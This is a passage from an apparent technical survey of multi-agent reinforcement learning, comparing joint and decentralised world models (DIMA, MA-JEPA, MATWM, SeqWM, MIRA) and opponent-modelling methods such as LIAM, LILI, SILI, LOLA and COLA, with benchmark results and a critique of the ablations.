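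When two agents controlled the ant or the walker, DIMA's lead over MARIE was smaller than the standard deviation across DIMA's runs. On HalfCheetah, MARIE's average score fell from 4,045 to 1,738 as the number of agents controlling the robot grew from two to six, while DIMA's fell by only about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues argue that local predictions work poorly for these tasks because the joints of one body strongly affect each other.

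All three models take in every agent's action in some form, so the comparison doesn't test whether knowing the joint action helps. DIMA also differs from the others in several ways, including its diffusion network, its use of the full state, and its reward predictor. In a separate experiment, the model kept the diffusion approach but received all the actions at once, like an ordinary joint model. This version performed about as well as DIMA on average, though its final scores varied more between runs. Taking in actions one at a time therefore seems to make training more reliable, but most of DIMA's lead over MARIE and MAMBA probably has other causes.

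Both versions in that experiment kept every agent's actions. To measure what joint actions contribute, the researchers would have to train the same network on the same states with only one agent's action and let it average over the other agents' actions.

They also tested whether the order of the actions matters, using the two-agent ant and four denoising steps, so each agent's action entered twice. They compared three orders on 100 stretches of recorded movement. The total errors grew at almost the same rate in all three, and the imagined ants looked alike until about the twelfth step. Two agents allow few orders, so the test is weak evidence about large teams.

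DIMA needs at least one denoising step per agent for every imagined step. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulties with hundreds of agents and suggest handling agents in groups. Among other recent designs, *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also builds predictions agent by agent, and *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses a joint predictor only in training.

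### Multiplayer video models

Several models from 2026 predict what every player in a video game will see, given all the players' actions. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) modelled two-against-two matches of Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. They recorded 10,000 hours of matches between copies of one bot and used them to train a diffusion model with 5 billion parameters, which generates all four players' views at 20 frames per second.

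The game is a good example of a joint transition function because it is nearly deterministic once all four players' actions are known. A model that receives only one player's actions has to predict what the other three cars will do without their players' actions. In the single-player model, cars that left the view were often gone when the camera turned back, and some cars merged with the ball. Cars rarely disappeared this way in the four-player model, and Hu and colleagues never saw one merge with the ball. The four-player model also received all four camera views, so the extra actions are only part of the explanation.

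The four-player model needed more training data than the single-player model. Each four-player training step processes about four times as many views as a single-player step. With a fixed budget of 1.6 million views, a four-player model trained from scratch produced very poor video. Training first on single views and then on all four made up most of the difference in quality from the single-player model, which still had the best image quality for any one view. With twice the budget, training the four-player model from scratch worked adequately.

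Hu and colleagues also withheld some players' actions at random during training. When a player's actions are missing, the model makes that car play plausibly, as the bots would. It then predicts the marginal dynamics, averaged over the behaviour in its training data. This works if the player behaves like the bots, but a person with a different style would choose actions with different probabilities.

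The bots' habits caused errors even when the model received every player's actions. The bots boosted towards the ball at the start of almost every match, so the training data contained too few kickoffs without a boost for the model to learn what happens then. As a result, the model sometimes made a car boost at kickoff when its human player hadn't pressed the key. About 40 minutes of human play contained around 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no player had input. Gaps in coverage don't always lead to failure, however, since the model could keep a scene stable when every car stood still, which never occurred in the data.

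*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model for two players in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A vision-language model judged whether the generated videos showed what they should. One player's movements appeared correctly in the other's view in 68% of tests, but a simple structure built by one player appeared in the other's view in only 21%, although two comparison models scored zero on this building test. The model has no lasting memory of the world, so the players' surroundings begin to diverge once they lose sight of each other.

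Other models extend the approach to more kinds of task and view. *MultiWorld* (2026) covers both a multiplayer game and robots that handle objects together, and *PAWA* (2026) predicts a panorama around each player as well as the player's own view.

The tests of MIRA and Solaris measure how well the models predict, based on whether the images look right, the views agree, and the cars or characters act as commanded. Neither project trained a team inside its model, and Savva and colleagues list developing policies as a future use of their system. The bots in MIRA's data learned to play in the game itself, using its exact internal state.

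Training agents inside such a model would also require a reward, but these models generate only video. In Rocket League, the obvious reward is the score on the screen, which is one of the details that MIRA gets wrong, mainly just after a goal.

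## World models that each agent can use on its own

An agent usually can't run a joint world model on its own while acting, because each predicted step depends on what its partners are about to do.

MAMBA's agents use the world model when they act, but they have to exchange messages at every step. Agents trained with MARIE or DIMA act without the model, so they can't plan ahead with it or use its memory, a compact summary of what an agent has seen and done. This summary helps when an enemy moves out of sight.

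An agent that still uses its memory after training must be able to build it the same way it did during training. Suppose the first box robot's memory includes its partner's current action during training. The policy can then learn to lift exactly when the partner lifts, which never tips the box. Once the robots act on their own, the first robot no longer has that information, and its policy has never learned to choose an action without it.

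Researchers have tried to solve this by using the joint predictor only during training, having each agent guess its teammates' actions, or having agents share their plans.

### A joint predictor for training only

In *MA-JEPA*, each agent $i$ keeps a local state $s^i$ with two parts. The history $h^i$ summarises the agent's own past codes and actions, and the code $z^i$ describes its current situation. An encoder $E$ turns each new observation $o^i$ into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures its main features. A second network, $q$, combines the embedding with the history to produce the code.

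One imagined step works as follows:

1. Each agent's policy chooses an action from that agent's local state.
2. Each agent updates its history with its own code and action.
3. A joint predictor $J$ takes in all the local states and actions, and predicts the embedding of each agent's next observation. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends.
4. Each agent feeds its predicted embedding into $q$ to get its next code.

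The agents therefore use the same network $q$ in both settings, and only the source of the embedding differs:

$$\text{acting: } z'^i \sim q\big(\cdot\,|\,h'^i,\,E(o'^i)\big) \qquad \text{imagining: } z'^i \sim q\big(\cdot\,|\,h'^i,\,J_i(s^1,\dots,s^n,a_1,\dots,a_n)\big)$$

If both robots lift the box in an imagined round, the joint predictor gives the first robot the embedding of a rising box. The robot learns what it would have seen but doesn't receive its partner's action directly. After training, the agents no longer need the joint predictor or the central critic.

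The name stands for multi-agent joint-embedding predictive architecture. "Joint" refers to embedding both the input and the target of a prediction, not to joint actions. Because the model predicts embeddings, it doesn't have to reproduce every detail of an observation. But an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same embedding, so an extra training term keeps the embeddings spread out.

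Training pulls each predicted embedding towards the real one, but this doesn't guarantee that predicted and real embeddings have the same distribution. For example, if an attack succeeds half the time, the best single prediction may lie between success and failure and match neither.

*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, DMAWM. Each agent has its own module, which processes only local information when the agent acts. A shared environment module learns to generate imagined states with the same separation between agents. This separation is meant to prevent spurious correlations, in which one agent's state depends on another's in a way that local information can't reproduce. DMAWM's shared module generates the agents' imagined states, whereas MA-JEPA's joint predictor supplies only the observation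 part and each agent works out the rest.

### Results after 100,000 steps

*MA-JEPA* compares the two methods with MAPPO, QMIX and the Multi-Agent Transformer on eight SMAC maps. Each method had the same number of real steps and up to three training runs per map. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

| SMAC map | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
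| 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 100,000 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 13.7 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 100,000 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 31.3 |
| 8 marines on each side | 100,000 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 83.0 |
| MMM (three types of unit) | 100,000 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| So many banelings | 100,000 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 77.0 | 21.7 |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 100,000 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
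| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 200,000 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MA-JEPA had the best or joint-best result on four of the eight maps, but DMAWM had a slightly higher average win rate across all eight, 85.8% to 84.0%. Most of the differences between them are too small to interpret with so few runs. On the corridor map, DMAWM's standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so its average of 50% combines very good and very bad runs.

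The clearest difference is in the battle against four zealots, where the stalkers must repeatedly approach, shoot and retreat. The researchers suspect this pattern lasts longer than the five steps MA-JEPA imagines at a time. But DMAWM imagined only four steps at a time in the same comparison and won 95.7% of its battles, so a short horizon can't be the whole explanation.

Both world models beat MAPPO on seven maps, often by a wide margin. Much of this advantage could come from reusing data. MAPPO collects 3,200 steps, passes over them 5 to 15 times and then discards them, so it got only about 31 batches from a budget of 100,000 steps. MA-JEPA keeps its experience in a buffer. Each time it trains the policies on a stored sequence of 64 steps, it can start a five-step imagined trajectory from almost every step, which gives around 300 imagined steps.

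QMIX also reuses data, but its settings suited longer training. It lowered its exploration rate gradually from 100% to 5% over the first 100,000 steps. On six of the maps, that was the entire training budget, so the agents chose many of their actions at random for most of the run. A single-agent world model might also look good against baselines with these settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the joint predictor contributes.

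The ablations, which remove parts of the method, don't settle this either, because every version tested keeps the joint predictor and uses it to imagine what happens next. The versions differ in whether errors in the joint predictor's outputs also train the networks that build the local states. Averaged over three maps, the full method won 77.0% of battles. The win rate was 71.1% without training from the embedding errors, 69.8% without training from errors in the predicted rewards and other outcomes, and 73.9% without either.

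### Guessing what teammates will do

MATWM (Multi-Agent Transformer World Model) has no joint predictor. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents one shared network, but each agent imagines the future separately. An imagined step has four parts:

1. From the history of the agent's own codes, a *teammate predictor* estimates how likely each teammate is to choose each action.
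2. The policy chooses an action from the agent's code, its memory and these probabilities.
3. The world model takes in the agent's own code and action, and updates the memory.
4. From the memory, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode ends.

During training, the teammate predictor learns from the actions that teammates really took. After training, it needs only the agent's own history.

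The predicted actions go to the policy and its critic, but not to the part of the model that predicts the next code. That part still learns marginal dynamics, conditioned on the agent's own history, so it becomes outdated when teammates change. MATWM reduces this problem by giving experience a training weight that decays exponentially with age, so the world model learns mainly from recent experience.

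In the earlier example of 200 lifts, a model that sees only the first robot's action estimates that the box rises 55% of the time, although the current rate is 90%. Halving each round's weight every 50 rounds gives the latest 100 rounds 80% of the total weight and raises the estimate to 76%. The drawback is that older rounds count for little.

Imagining separately also affects the critic, because the agents' imagined futures can contradict each other. The box may have risen in one agent's future but still be on the floor in its partner's. A central critic can't combine these states, so each agent's critic uses its teammates' predicted actions instead.

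Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on 12 SMAC maps, with four runs each, using 50,000 steps on the nine easier maps and 200,000 on the three harder ones. MATWM's median win rate, averaged over the maps, was 61.1%, compared with 57.1% for MARIE, 45.4% for MAMBA and 24.3% for QPLEX, the best method without a world model. MBVD, an earlier method with a world model, reached 17.3%, less than the 20.7% of QMIX, which has none, so imagined data don't guarantee an advantage even when training uses few steps.

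MATWM slightly outperformed MARIE even though its predictions of the next code don't use teammates' actions or observations. Joint information may therefore matter less on these maps than the rest of the design. But MATWM also includes several improvements from single-agent world models that MARIE lacks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of leaving out joint information from the effect of those improvements.

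The ablations are more informative. The table gives win rates for the first three tasks and average rewards for the others.

| Task | Full method | No teammate predictor | No preference for recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 83.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| 8 marines on each side | 65.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| So many banelings | 74.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
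| Pistonball (20 agents) | 92.6 | 90.3 | 85.1 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 146.8 | 130.0 | 133.5 |
| Pure Coordination | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Preferring recent data helped on every task, possibly because teammates' behaviour changes and makes old experience misleading. Recent data also covers the situations that improved agents now reach, so it might help even if teammates never changed. Deihim and colleagues report that performance sometimes dipped during training before recovering. They suspect that the policies were changing faster than the world model could adapt, even with the preference for recent data.

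Without the teammate predictor, the agents won no battles on two maps. Deihim and colleagues conclude that modelling teammates' actions matters most in large teams that must coordinate closely. But QMIX, which has no teammate predictor, won 60% of its battles with eight marines after the same number of steps, so predicting teammates can't be essential for that map. Removing the predictor probably made this particular system fail to learn. In Pistonball, which has 20 agents, removing the predictor lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

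The teammate predictor also gives an agent no new information when the agent acts, because it computes its predictions only from that agent's own history. Its advantage must come from training, when it learns from recorded actions which parts of that history indicate what teammates will do next. The policy then receives this information in a form that is easy to use.

### Passing plans along a chain

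Zhao and colleagues let their robots communicate. In SeqWM (Sequential World Model), the agents plan in order, and each one receives the plans of those before it. Write $e^i$ for the message that agent $i$ receives, which contains its predecessors' planned actions and predicted codes. Its model predicts its own next code from its current code, its action and this message:

$$\hat z^i_{t+1} = D^i(z^i_t,\,a^i_t,\,e^i_t)$$

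To choose an action, each agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads the latest plans of its predecessors.
2. It samples 536 possible action sequences, each three steps long. Its policy suggests 24 of them, and the rest are random variations around a current best guess.
3. The model predicts the outcome of each sequence. The agent scores it by adding up the predicted rewards and a critic's estimate of what follows.
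4. It moves its best guess towards the 64 highest-scoring sequences, and repeats the sampling and scoring up to six times.
5. It carries out the first action of its plan and passes the whole plan on.

As in the Multi-Agent Transformer, each agent can match the choices of those before it. The first agent receives no plans, so its model still averages over what the others might do, and only the last agent can take the whole joint action into account. During training, the agents' order changes at random and some messages are withheld, so every agent learns to plan with varying amounts of information.

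Each robot plans at a fixed rate using the latest plans it has received, so the robots don't have to wait for one another. If a message is lost, a robot can use the later steps of the previous plan. Planning time therefore need not grow with the size of the team, although the received plans may be slightly out of date.

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared SeqWM with MARIE and three methods without a world model: HASAC, MAPPO and the Multi-Agent Transformer. SeqWM learned fastest and achieved the highest returns on tasks for two robot hands, such as throwing and catching an object or removing the cap from a pen. It also quickly reached success rates near 100% on two tasks for four-legged robots, passing through a narrow gate and herding another robot. When five robots had to pass through the gate, they slowed down and went through one at a time.

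The researchers then transferred the policies to two physical four-legged robots in an 8 × 5 metre room. The robots pushed a 6 kg box too wide for one robot to steer, passed through a one-metre gap and herded a wheeled robot that moved away from whichever robot was nearer. They got all positions from a motion-capture system with eight cameras. The experiments show that SeqWM can run on real robots. For these experiments, though, Zhao and colleagues describe individual runs and don't report success rates or compare SeqWM with other methods, so its reliability on physical robots is unclear.

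Their ablations come closer to measuring the value of information about other agents. In one test, they recorded 50,000 steps of two robot hands moving at random in front of a bottle cap. They trained three models with equal numbers of parameters on these data: a sequential one, a centralised one that received all the information at once, and a decentralised one in which each hand's model received only that hand's information. On new data, the sequential and centralised models had similarly small errors, while the decentralised model's errors were much larger.

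The partner's behaviour stayed the same throughout this test, so outdated data can't explain the gap. The decentralised model lacked information it needed. But knowing the partner's action helps most when the partner moves at random. Suppose the first box robot lifts and its model has to predict whether the box will rise (1) or not (0). If the partner lifts half the time, the best prediction without knowing its action is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the partner lifts 90% of the time, the best prediction is 0.9, and the error falls to 0.09. A decentralised model might therefore do much better than it did in this test if the partner were trained and its behaviour predictable.

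In another ablation, the full method performed best on the task. DecWM, in which each agent planned with its own model and received no messages, did worse. A version with no world model, in which agents exchanged only single-step messages, did worst. A private world model was therefore more useful than single-step messages alone, and adding shared plans helped further.

DecWM has neither its partners' predicted codes nor their planned actions, either during training or when acting. Its lower score could therefore reflect worse predictions, or it could reflect that an agent cooperates more easily when it knows what its partner is about to do. The way agents combine messages also matters. When Zhao and colleagues processed messages with a recurrent network, which reads them one after another, performance on the bottle-cap task was worse than with no messages.

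### Separate models that pool their experience

Agents can also learn world models that contain no joint actions. Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models*, gave each agent its own version of DreamerV2, the single-agent method that MAMBA extends. They compared four ways of training on four small SMAC maps, with ten runs each:

- **Independent training:** each agent learns only from its own experience.
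- **Shared experience:** the agents keep separate models but pool their recorded steps to train most parts of them.
- **Shared imagination:** the agents keep separate models but pool their imagined trajectories to train their policies and critics.
- **Centralised training:** all agents use one model and one policy, trained on everyone's experience.

Independent training did worst on every map. Centralised training did best on the two maps where two agents face one enemy. On the two maps with equal armies, agents that shared experience or imagination learned faster than those trained centrally.

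Even the centralised model predicts each agent's next code only from that agent's own observations and actions, so this result doesn't show that world models need joint information. Pooling the agents' data provides more examples but no information about what teammates were doing at the time. With three marines, for instance, a shared buffer fills three times as fast as a private one. The independent models must therefore have struggled at least partly because they had too little data.

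In further tests, the agents shared only the steps on which their predictions or value estimates were unusually poor. To share about 5% of their experience, they chose steps whose error was at least 1.64 standard deviations above the recent average. Sharing 1% or 5% often worked as well as sharing everything, or better. Zeng and Zhang suggest that the rest of the experience is redundant or distracting.

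*Dreamer-CPC* (2026) also gives each agent its own model, but the model learns from messages as well as from the agent's own observations and actions. The messages can give an agent information it couldn't have found alone, which pooled training data can't provide once the agents are acting.

### Measuring what joint actions add

*Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (Wang and Meger, 2026) introduces MMSA, which combines a joint-action world model with a QMIX-style mixing network. The world model predicts three steps ahead, and the mixing network uses these predictions to estimate the team's value. Each agent still chooses its actions from its own observations. On SMACv2, a version of SMAC with random starting positions and unit types, the win rate without the world model levelled off at around 50%, well below that of the full method.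 Because this test removed the entire world model, it doesn't show what the joint action contributes to the model.

That test removed the predicted states together with the information about joint actions. Another version removed the learned embeddings of states and actions, and did even worse. But the agents also use these embeddings to evaluate their own actions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the joint-action information either.

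A world model wasn't necessary for good results on SMACv2. After 5 million steps, MMSA and HPN-QMIX each won 81% of battles. HPN-QMIX has no world model, and its networks handle the units in any order. MMSA also learned more slowly at first, perhaps because its model needs more data when the battles vary a lot. On the original SMAC maps, MMSA won 93% after 2 million steps, compared with 63% for MAMBA, but both methods use joint information.

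None of the ablations of MA-JEPA, MATWM, SeqWM and MMSA removes only the other agents' actions. MA-JEPA would be well suited to such a test, because researchers could hide the teammates' actions from its joint predictor, both when fitting the model and when imagining, while keeping all the local states and the agent's own action. The agents would still have the same memory, the same amount of imagined data and the same information when acting.

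The effect might be small even if joint actions matter a lot to the environment. Each policy chooses an action from its agent's local state, so a predictor that sees all the local states can often infer what the teammates will do. If their policies were fixed and always chose the same action in the same state, the predictor could in principle infer every action and would lose nothing by not seeing them. It would lose more while the agents were exploring, or when it learned from old data in which the agents had taken different actions in the same states. Researchers would therefore need to run the test at several stages of training, with both old and recent data.

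## Predicting and influencing what the other agents will do

To choose well, an agent has to forecast its partners' actions as well as know what each joint action leads to. In the box task, if the partner lifts with probability $p$, lifting earns $2p - 0.5$ more than waiting on average. A wrong forecast of $p$ reduces the robot's reward only if it changes the robot's decision. If $p is really 0.9$, a robot that estimates it at 0.2 will wait and lose an average of 1.3 per round, while one that estimates it at 0.6 will still lift and lose nothing.

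Joint-action learners predict a partner's next action by counting its past actions, which assumes that the learner can see those actions and that the partner's behavior does not change. The methods below relax one or both assumptions.

### Inferring a partner's policy from local observations

LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling) is a method for an agent that can't see its partner's observations or actions when it acts. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) trained one agent with partners that followed one of ten fixed policies, without telling the agent which one.

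An encoder with a memory turns the agent's own observations and past actions into an embedding $z_t$. From $z_t$ alone, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the partner sees and does at that moment. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\,\big\|f_o(z_t) - o^{-i}_t\big\|^2 - \log f_\pi(a^{-i}_t|z_t)\,\Big],$$

where $f_o$ and $f_\pi$ are the decoder's two outputs, $o^{-i}_t$ and $a^{-i}_t$ are the partner's true observation and action, and $H$ is the length of the episode. The partner's records are needed only for this loss. After training, the decoder goes and the policy acts on the agent's own observation and $z_t$. MATWM's teammate predictor works in much the same way.

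One test was a two-way version of the speaker-listener task. Each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour. In one episode, a red agent's embedding first indicated blue, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how its partner reacted, and after about ten steps it turned towards the red landmark. Over many episodes, the decoder identified both the agent's colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

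Papoudakis and colleagues also tested a foraging task and a chase in which the agent was the prey, with five runs per method. In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent with full access to its partner's observations and actions than to those of an agent with a memory but no partner model. They also tested a version whose decoder reconstructed the agent's own action and next observation instead of the partner's. It had the lowest returns of all versions tested in the speaker-listener task, so having an extra prediction task doesn't explain the gain.

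These agents met the same ten policies in testing as in training, and none of those partners was learning. The method also needs the partner's actions to affect what the agent observes. In the foraging task, where the agent sees only four cells in each direction, it predicted its partner's actions less accurately. If the partner's actions don't affect the agent's observations, the embedding becomes an average over the possible partners, and the agent can use only the marginal dynamics.

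### Predicting only what reaches the agent

LIAM's decoder reconstructs everything the partner sees and does, most of which may not matter. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) introduces *influence-based abstraction* with the example of a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

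Let agent $i$'s local state $x_i$ contain every variable that directly affects its observations and rewards. The *influence sources* $u$ are the outside variables and actions that act directly on $x_i$. If $l_i$ is the history of the agent's local states and actions, its local transitions are

$$P(x'_i|l_i,a_i) = \sum_{u} P(x'_i|x_i,u,a_i)\; I(u|l_i).$$

This has the same form as the marginal dynamics, with $u$ in place of everyone else's actions. The *influence* $I$ is a forecast of $u$ alone. In one example, a satellite can plan a route for a Mars rover, which has to predict when a plan will arrive but doesn't have to track the satellite's battery. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that an agent can compute an exact best response from such a local model if the other agents' policies are fixed.

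Calculating the exact influence usually takes too much computation, so Suau, He and colleagues (2022) estimated it with neural networks in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*. In their traffic task, each agent controls the lights at one junction, and $u$ consists of four yes-or-no variables that indicate whether a car is about to enter from each incoming lane. Each agent trains in its own small simulator, where the network determines when cars appear. From time to time, a simulation of the whole city supplies fresh data for retraining the networks. Training 100 junctions for 4 million steps took less than 6 hours, whereas the full simulation would have taken more than 10 days. The forecasts mattered, since the agents did badly with untrained networks.

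Because all the agents were learning at once, the forecasts went out of date. In the traffic task with 25 agents, the forecasting networks needed retraining at least once every million steps. In a warehouse task, where robots compete with their neighbours for items on shared shelves, training the networks once at the start was enough, and retraining them every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. Suau and colleagues suggest that an outdated forecast gives each agent a slightly wrong but stationary environment, which can be easier to learn in than a correct one that keeps changing. They also prove that an outdated forecast leads to the same best policy if the best action's value exceeds the next best's by more than twice the error in the values. The box robot that estimates 0.6 instead of 0.9 is a small example of this.

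This approach requires knowing the influence sources and having a simulator for each region. It also reduces computation only when the regions are loosely coupled. For two robots at either end of one box, the influence source is the partner's action, so there is nothing to leave out of the simulation.

### Predicting how the partner will change

A partner may follow one strategy during an episode and another in the next, depending on what the agent did. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent) for this case. They describe the partner's strategy in episode $k$ by a short list of numbers, $z^k$, which changes between episodes:

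$$z^{k+1} \sim f(\cdot\,|\,z^k,\tau^k)$$

Here $\tau^k$ is the agent's own record of states, actions and rewards in episode $k$. Nobody observes $z$, so LILI learns it indirectly. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the last episode into a prediction of the next strategy, and a decoder uses that prediction to forecast the agent's transitions and rewards:

$$\max \sum_k \sum_t \log p\big(s^k_{t+1}, r^k_t \,\big|\, s^k_t, a^k_t, z^k\big), \qquad z^k = \mathcal{E}(\tau^{k-1})$$

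This objective doesn't include the partner's actions, so LILI works even without a record of them. But this also means $z$ can encode anything else that changes between episodes, such as wear on a gripper.

The policy takes in $z^k$ and maximises the discounted reward over the current and all future episodes. Suppose the second robot copies whatever the first did in the previous round, and both have been waiting. If the first robot maximises only the current round's reward, it predicts that its partner will wait, so it waits too, and the pair earns 0 in every round. If it lifts every time, the pair earns −0.5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 8.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 per round.

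Xie and colleagues tested LILI on a real air hockey table with two robot arms, a striker and a blocker. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard single-agent method, learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, compared with 91% for LILI. The blocker also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. When the blocker learned to maximise only the reward for the current shot, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. With the full version of LILI, 41% of shots went left. The maximum possible was about half, because this striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

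Against one human expert, the version that predicts the opponent but doesn't try to influence it blocked 29 of 40 shots, and SAC blocked 18. The full version was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against a robot's precise shots but failed when a human's were a little off. The influence result therefore holds only for a scripted striker.

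### Keeping the partner's strategy stable

Learning how a partner moves between strategies, and how to respond to each, takes a lot of experience. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) introduces SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), in which the agent instead tries to stop its partner from changing strategies, so that it only has to learn one response in a more stationary task.

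SILI keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{task}} - \beta\,d(z^k,z^{k-1})$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the predicted strategy has moved since the last episode. Sorting strategies into discrete categories, so that $d$ is 1 after a change and 0 otherwise, gave a more consistent signal than a continuous distance. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.5$. In a separate test on one task, values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked best. The agent never learned to keep its partner's strategy stable when stability had less weight, and it neglected the task when stability had more.

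Stability alone doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones. The copying robot is perfectly stable whether the first robot always waits or always lifts, and only the task reward favours lifting.

Wang and colleagues used seven simulated tasks with scripted partners. In a driving task, the agent overtakes a slower car while both avoid a hazard in the middle lane. If the agent moves left early enough, the other driver moves right the next time; otherwise, that driver cuts into whichever lane the agent used last. Only SILI learned to avoid all collisions.

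In another task, a speaker tells a listener which of three goals to visit, using a code that the listener has to work out. If the listener passes close to the speaker, the speaker keeps its code. Otherwise, it may switch. SILI learned to make this detour by about the 250th episode and then got better at reaching the goals. LILI found the detour around the 1,250th episode but soon gave it up because it lowered its task reward. SILI also beat an agent that was told the speaker's code. However, SILI's reward in this task came from directly observing whether the code had changed, a signal that LILI didn't have.

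All seven tasks are scripted so that some behaviour keeps the partner's strategy fixed. No behaviour would do this with a partner like the air hockey striker, who changes aim after every shot. Even when the agent can stabilise its partner, it can do so without losing reward in the long run only if one of the stable strategies is as good for the agent as any other.

### Shaping the partner's next learning step

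If the partner is itself a reinforcement learner, an agent can calculate how it will change instead of learning this from data. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced such a method, LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. A naive partner takes the step

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

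A LOLA agent tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, its return after that step. A first-order approximation of this return is $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$, which leads to the update

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is ordinary learning with step size $\delta$. The correction multiplies two things: how much agent 1 gains when its partner's parameters change, and how agent 1's own parameters alter the partner's next step. (Foerster and colleagues call it a second-order correction, because it contains second derivatives.)

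In the box task, if the robots lift with probabilities $x$ and $y$, their average reward is $2xy - 0.5x - 0.5y$. When $x$ is 0.4 and $y$ is 0.2, the ordinary gradient for the first robot is $2y - 0.5 = -0.1$, so a naive learner lifts less. With $\eta = 0.5$, LOLA adds a correction of $0.5 \times (2x - 0.5) \times 2 = 0.3$, because lifting more teaches the partner to lift. The sum is 0.2, so the LOLA robot lifts more. But if both robots lift only 20% of the time, the correction is −0.1, and LOLA moves the pair towards waiting even faster than naive learning does. LOLA accounts for only one small learning step ahead, which isn't enough to find a better plan from a bad start.

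LOLA's best-known result is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players receive −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player receives −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows how often agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, and their average reward, over 50 runs.

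| Both agents use | Tit-for-tat | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive learning, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Naive learners treat each other as fixed, and defecting against a fixed partner earns more reward than cooperating. A LOLA agent takes into account that responding to defection with defection changes what its partner learns.

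In these runs, each agent could read its partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues removed this access in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns a point, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners collected coins indiscriminately, so about 50% were their own colour. For LOLA agents, the share was about 80% with access to the parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them from observed behaviour. Having to estimate the parameters therefore removed roughly two thirds of the improvement over naive learners.

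### Partners who model back

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. This mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each per round. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned −1.28, and the naive learner earned −1.54. When one of two LOLA agents instead correctly assumed that its partner used LOLA, both earned less, −1.17 for that agent and −1.14 for its partner.

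Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, studied what happens when the agents keep going. An agent of order $n+1$ assumes that its partner makes the update of order $n$:

$$h_1^{n+1} = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+h_2^{n})$$

If these updates converge as $n$ grows, each agent anticipates what the other actually does, but the updates don't always converge. In a simple two-player game with a look-ahead rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the mismatch between assumed and actual updates fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order. With a rate of 1, the mismatch rose from 128 to 131,072.

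COLA avoids the infinite regress by training two neural networks to output updates that match each other's assumptions. The mismatch was close to zero at both rates, and COLA converged over a wider range of rates than LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, it came near the best total payoff but did not find tit-for-tat.

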